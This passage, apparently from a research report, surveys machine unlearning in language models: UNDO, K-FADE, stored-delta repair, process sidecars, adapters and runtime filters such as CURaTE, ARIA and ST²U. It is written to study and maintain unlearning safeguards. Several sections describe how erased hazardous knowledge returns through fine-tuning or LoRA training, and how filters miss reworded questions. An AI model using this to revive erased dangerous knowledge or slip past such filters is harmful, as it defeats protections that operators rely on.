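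UNDO resembles weight distortion, the noise-based method that Siddiqui and colleagues used on image classifiers, but it repairs the damage by training on the unlearned model's outputs instead of a labelled retain set. UNDO keeps part of the original network, so the proof doesn't cover it and the evidence for it is only experimental.

UNDO's results were less impressive on a real language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. It made WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material harder to relearn, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 5%. Other hardening methods reached a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues think UNDO's results were weaker because the repair used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. A company with more computing power could test that. Many companies already distil large models into cheaper ones,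 so unlearning first would add little to the cost.

### Data is not the same as knowledge

Even exact unlearning guarantees only that a model is the same as one that never trained on certain records. The model may still contain the information in those records. If someone has her own posts deleted but a friend's post with her address remains in the retain set, the reference model may contain her address, and so may a perfectly unlearned model. In the Enron experiment described earlier, a model that had never trained on the test addresses still produced 13% of them. Other facts that a model retains may also imply the missing one.

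Qiu and colleagues distinguish requests to forget particular texts from requests to forget everything about a person, book or subject. Formal guarantees cover the first kind. For the second, someone first has to turn the request into a list of texts, and the guarantee covers only the texts on that list. For a subject such as virology, which overlaps with ordinary biology, it may be unclear which texts belong on the list.

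No one can confirm exact unlearning by examining the finished model, either. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training twice on the same data can give different weights, and training on different data can give the same weights. The guarantee is about how the model was trained, so checking it means checking the training records.

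## Testing and repairing a model after each update

A company usually can't guarantee the erasure of knowledge that a large language model picked up in pretraining. If it controls the weights, though, it can check every new version before users get it and repair any version in which erased knowledge has returned. For each update, the operator would:

1. Train a copy of the deployed model on the new data, saving the weights at several points along the way.
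2. Ask every saved version a private set of questions about the erased knowledge.
3. Give the reference model the same update and the same questions.
4. Take each model's highest score and compare the two.
5. Release the new version if the gap is small. If the gap is large, repair the model and test it again, or go back to the previous weights.

The operator needs several saved versions because recovery of the unlearned knowledge can peak partway through a run and fade by the end, and the next update could bring back knowledge that surfaced only briefly. The highest of several scores tends to be a little too high by chance, so the reference model's score has to be the highest from the same number of versions.

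Few operators have a reference model for a large language model, but they can use the original model as a control, as Wang and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments, or a smaller model that has never trained on the subject. An operator could also teach the model some invented facts before release and unlearn them along with the real ones, since making a copy that never learned the invented facts takes little compute. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts from fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, so a good score on the invented facts could overstate how well the real ones were erased.

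The test questions and logs have to stay out of the training data. For a model that trains on its own input, the test inputs have to be long enough to trigger a weight update. When the deletion was a privacy request, the list of questions and answers about the person is itself personal data. The operator could store a hash of each answer instead, but anyone with the hash of a date of birth could find the date by hashing every possible date.

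A test with fewer questions can reliably detect only larger recoveries of unlearned knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error of 1.3 points for Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so chance alone could move a score by two or three points. A test about a single person might have only 20 questions, which gives a standard error of about 11 points when the score is near 50%. If each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a product that updates and runs the test twelve times a day will get one about every four days on average.

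### Reapplying the unlearning update

The operator could repair a model by running the whole unlearning method again. In the *CURaTE* experiments, methods that train the model or an adapter took 3 to 5.5 minutes for each batch of requests from three people, not counting time spent finding good settings. But rerunning the method requires the forget set, which the operator may have deleted.

McKinney and colleagues tested a cheaper repair. The operator stores the change that unlearning made to the weights and adds it to the fine-tuned model:

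repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This takes no data and no training. They tried it with their own unlearning method, K-FADE, and with two earlier ones, RMU and ELM.

K-FADE uses a few large steps, each of which tries to raise the loss on the forget set while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible:

new weights = old weights + η × G⁻¹ × gradient of the forget-set loss

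G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, measures how strongly the model's outputs on the retain set respond to changes in the weights. Multiplying the forget-set gradient by G's inverse shrinks the step for weights that strongly affect those outputs. Suppose two weights have the same forget-set gradient, but the retained outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the second. K-FADE moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Gradient ascent would move both equally, disturbing the retained outputs about 25 times as much for the same increase in forget-set loss.

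For a model with seven billion weights, the full matrix would have about 49 quintillion entries. K-FADE replaces it with an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer's weights separately and summarises each layer's block of the matrix with two much smaller matrices.

On Zephyr-7B, eight K-FADE steps cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as much as RMU did. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. On 30,000 general instructions, K-FADE changed the model's outputs about 40% less than RMU did.

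McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, with all the weights free to change, on Wikitext, harmless biology papers from WMDP's retain set, or a small part of the forget set. The models regained nearly all of their lost biology accuracy. K-FADE models regained the least when trained on Wikitext, while RMU and ELM models returned to their original scores even on that data. Fine-tuning on the biology papers reversed K-FADE's unlearning too.

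Dang and colleagues saw much less recovery on Wikitext than McKinney and colleagues did, possibly because Dang's team trained only LoRA weights rather than the whole model. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that training on encyclopedia text is safe.

Adding the stored change back lowered biology accuracy again, even in models that had trained directly on forget-set passages. The repair restored only part of the unlearning, and it worked much better for K-FADE than for RMU or ELM. McKinney and colleagues present it as a cheap option for companies that fine-tune their own models or let customers fine-tune them through an online service, but it offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

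The comparison measures only biology accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the new learning survives the repair. In the earlier toy model, the repair undoes the new learning. Unlearning lowered the shared gate by 0.9, and three steps of training on the second item raised it back up to 0.81. Adding the stored −0.9 brings the gate to −0.09. The erased item's output drops from 4.03 to −0.47, which is close to zero, but the second item's output also drops, from 1.61 to −0.19, because the repair and the update both act on the same gate.

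Adding the full stored change can also overcorrect, because the fine-tuned model still contains part of the original unlearning. After only one step of training, the gate is at 0.46 and the stored change pushes it to −0.44. The erased output becomes −2.2, about as far from zero as it was before the repair. The operator can scale the stored change to the amount of recovery, or fine-tune the original model from before unlearning and add the change once at the end. The second option avoids applying the unlearning twice, but the operator has to keep a model that still has all the erased knowledge.

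### When later training has altered the stored change

Later training can also make a stored change out of date. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, studied this for the reverse operation, which removes a fine-tuning update by subtracting it. A model first learned some private facts, then went through safety training that taught it to refuse questions about the same subjects. Sweeney wanted to remove the private facts and keep the refusals.

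Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 1. Learning the private facts adds 0.5, and safety training then turns any weight w into 0.6w + 0.8. The released model's weight is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 = 1.7. Without the private facts, it would have been 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.4. Subtracting the original 0.5 from 1.7 gives 1.2, which is too low because safety training shrank the 0.5 to 0.3.

Sweeney's method estimates what the change has become by repeating the safety training from a starting point where the change is subtracted instead of added. In the example, this second run starts from 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and ends at 1.1. Half the difference between 1.7 and 1.1 is 0.3, and subtracting that from 1.7 gives the correct 1.4. Scaling the 0.5 would also have worked here because there is only one weight, but in a model with many weights, later training can turn the change in a new direction, which scaling the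 original can't correct. Sweeney calls the difference between the altered change and the original a process sidecar. The method subtracts a multiple of the original change and a multiple of the sidecar, and it picks the two multipliers by testing 24 combinations for forgetting, general skills and refusals.

Sweeney ran 20 trials on each of three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using invented secrets. A refusal score of 0 matched the released model, and 1 matched a model that had never learned the secrets. On this score, the process sidecar beat plain subtraction in all 60 trials, by an average of 0.33 to 0.44 depending on the model. Both methods hid the secrets about equally well. The result held in 70 further trials, ten of them on a model with eight billion weights. Gradient ascent also made the secrets harder to extract, but it moved refusals in the wrong direction by at least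 15 times the distance to the target.

The method needs the weights from before the model learned the secrets and one extra run of the safety training. With the same two things, an operator could run the safety training from those earlier weights and get a model that had never learned the secrets. Sweeney prefers to edit the released model because retraining would lose characteristics that came from its training history. An operator who mainly wants deletion would probably be better off retraining.

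Both options take more work as updates accumulate, because the operator has to repeat every update since the secrets went in. Sweeney tested only one round of safety training, so the experiments don't show how the method would work for a model that updates every week.

### How often a model might need repair

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a limit could be reached. Suppose a model scored 64% on questions about the erased knowledge before unlearning and 32% after it. The operator won't release a version that scores above 40%. Assume that each update closes 10% of the remaining gap to 64%:

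accuracy after n updates = 64 − 32 × 0.9ⁿ

The values in the last column apply if the operator repairs any version above the limit and each repair reverses half of the total rise above 32%.

| Updates | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 3 | 40.7% | 40.7%, repaired to 36.3% |
| 4 | 43.0% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 41.6%, repaired to 36.8% |
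| 6 | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| 7 | 48.7% | 42.0%, repaired to 37.0% |

The third update puts the model over the limit. After that, the model needs a repair every second update, because a partial repair doesn't bring it as far below the limit as the original unlearning did.

The 10% rate is an assumption. Estimating a real rate would require measurements over a long stream of updates, and the fine-tuning experiments described earlier covered one update at a time. At 5%, the limit would hold until the sixth update. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a single long run of unrelated fine-tuning closed about a quarter of the gap for NPO on Llama-3 and more than four fifths for RMU on Zephyr-7B. At those rates, the first update would reach or pass 40%. Small daily updates might close much less of the gap. Recovery may also start slowly and then speed up, so a constant rate may not fit.

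Because of measurement error, a model can score below the limit when its true accuracy is above it. On a test the size of WMDP's biology set, a model with a true accuracy of 40.7% would score below 40% about three times in ten. An operator who can't accept a true accuracy of 40% therefore has to act at a measured score below 40%.

### A frozen base with separate adapters

Instead of repairing the weights, the operator can freeze the base model and train a separate adapter, such as a set of LoRA weights, for each update. The operator can then undo an update by switching off its adapter. If a customer asks the company to delete the records used to train an adapter, the company can delete the adapter too.

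Freezing the base doesn't prevent recovery, because an adapter can change what the whole model does. Łucki and colleagues undid most of RMU's effect with 30 steps of LoRA training, which left the unlearned weights unchanged. In the toy model, an adapter that adds 0.71 to the gate has the same effect as training the gate itself. The operator therefore has to test the base with each adapter and with any combination of adapters that the product uses at the same time.

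The unlearning can also go into an adapter. O3 does this and adds a detector that sets how strongly the adapter applies to each question. *CURaTE* tests O3 on science questions, with one more topic erased at each of four stages. O3 cut accuracy on the erased questions to between 5% and 21%, but much of the knowledge reappeared when the researchers reworded them. On TOFU, O3's score for the authors it was meant to keep fell from 0.97 to 0.34 after the first stage and 0.09 after the second. These figures come from researchers with a rival method, but the failure on reworded questions is a good reason to include several wordings in the private test.

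An adapter works with the base model it was trained on. If the company updates the base, the adapter adds the same changes to different weights, so the result is as uncertain as that of reapplying a stored unlearning update. The company has to retest every adapter and probably retrain some. If it moves to a base model with a different structure, the old adapters won't fit, and the company has to redo any unlearning they contained, starting from the forget set.

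### Filters that work while the model answers

Some unlearning methods leave the knowledge in the model and use a filter to block it. These methods don't change the weights, so an update has no weight change to reverse, but it may change what the filter needs to recognise.

CURaTE uses a separate, much smaller model to detect questions that resemble a stored deletion request, and refuses them. The researchers trained this small model on pairs of questions that mean the same thing and pairs that look alike but mean different things. It doesn't need to train on the forget set, so a new request takes about 0.04 seconds to process. On four benchmarks, CURaTE refused about 93% of the questions it should have, and about 90% of its refusals were correct.

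The researchers tested CURaTE on at most ten stages of requests and point out that a real service might receive thousands or millions. Each stored request adds a chance of blocking a harmless question. If every request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching an unrelated question, 10,000 requests would block about 10% of unrelated questions. CURaTE also checks only the question, so it can't stop a model from mentioning an erased fact when answering a question that seems harmless.

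*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, which monitors the model's activations. ARIA uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, ARIA records how often it is active, its highest value, and its highest value in the first 64 tokens of the answer. A simple detector combines these numbers into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system answers "I don't know". Otherwise, it returns the model's output unchanged.

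This makes the filter's errors easy to bound:

average leakage ≤ share of erased cases missed × worst possible leakage

average damage ≤ share of harmless cases blocked × worst possible damage

The leakage bound assumes that the intervention reveals nothing. On two small models, ARIA cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from about 32% to 0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 1.4 points. Guessing on a multiple-choice test would score far above 0%, so the result reflects refusals. On TOFU, the comparison with the reference model gave a p-value of 0.0001, so the two were easy to distinguish. A filter that always refuses questions about one person also reveals that somebody asked for that person's data to be deleted.

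After further fine-tuning, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was still no higher than 0.25%. Li and colleagues don't state what data they used or how long the training lasted, so the result is only weak evidence that the detector would keep working through a year of updates. They also found that some of the detector's features represented the style of an answer, such as opening with "The correct answer is", and had little to do with cybersecurity. A later update that taught the model to begin its answers differently could therefore make the detector less accurate, even if the update was unrelated to the erased subject.

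*ST²U* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a filter corrects the model's activations at one token, but the model may return to the forbidden subject a few sentences later in the same answer. The method summarises the activations at one layer as 32 numbers and estimates whether they look more like activations from text with the restricted details or from a cleaned-up version of it. When the estimated risk is above a threshold, the method adjusts the activations to bring the risk back below it. It also keeps a running record of past corrections, which influences later ones.

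Restricted knowledge returned in 14% to 20% of tests with ST²U, compared with 30% to 59% for other methods that act while the model answers. When Chen and colleagues removed ST²U's record of past corrections on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rate at which restricted knowledge returned on WMDP rose from 14% to 38%. That model took 2.2 times as long to answer with the full method.

These filters depend on different things, so changes to the system affect them differently:

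| Filter | What it reads | If an update changes the model's weights | If the operator changes how the filter represents its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURaTE | The user's question | It matches questions as before | The operator has to recompute every stored request from its text |
| ARIA | Sparse features of the activations | It may miss erased material or block harmless answers | The operator has to retrain the detector on forget and retain examples |
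| ST²U | 32 numbers from one layer's activations | Its threshold may no longer fit | The operator has to fit the method again, using restricted and cleaned-up text |

Fitting ST²U to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 2.8 minutes, so an operator could refit it after every update. But Chen and colleagues fit it separately to each model and don't claim that a fitted version works on another one. Refitting also requires keeping the restricted text, which a company may not be allowed to do after a privacy request.

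Tests of a filtered model have to measure the filter as well as the model. In the hypothetical example, the model would score 64% after every update with the filter off, because nothing has erased the knowledge. With the filter on and refusals counted as wrong answers, it would score about 1.3% if the filter missed 2% of the questions. If an update changed the activations so that the filter missed 20%, the score would rise to about 13%, even though the model's knowledge hadn't changed.
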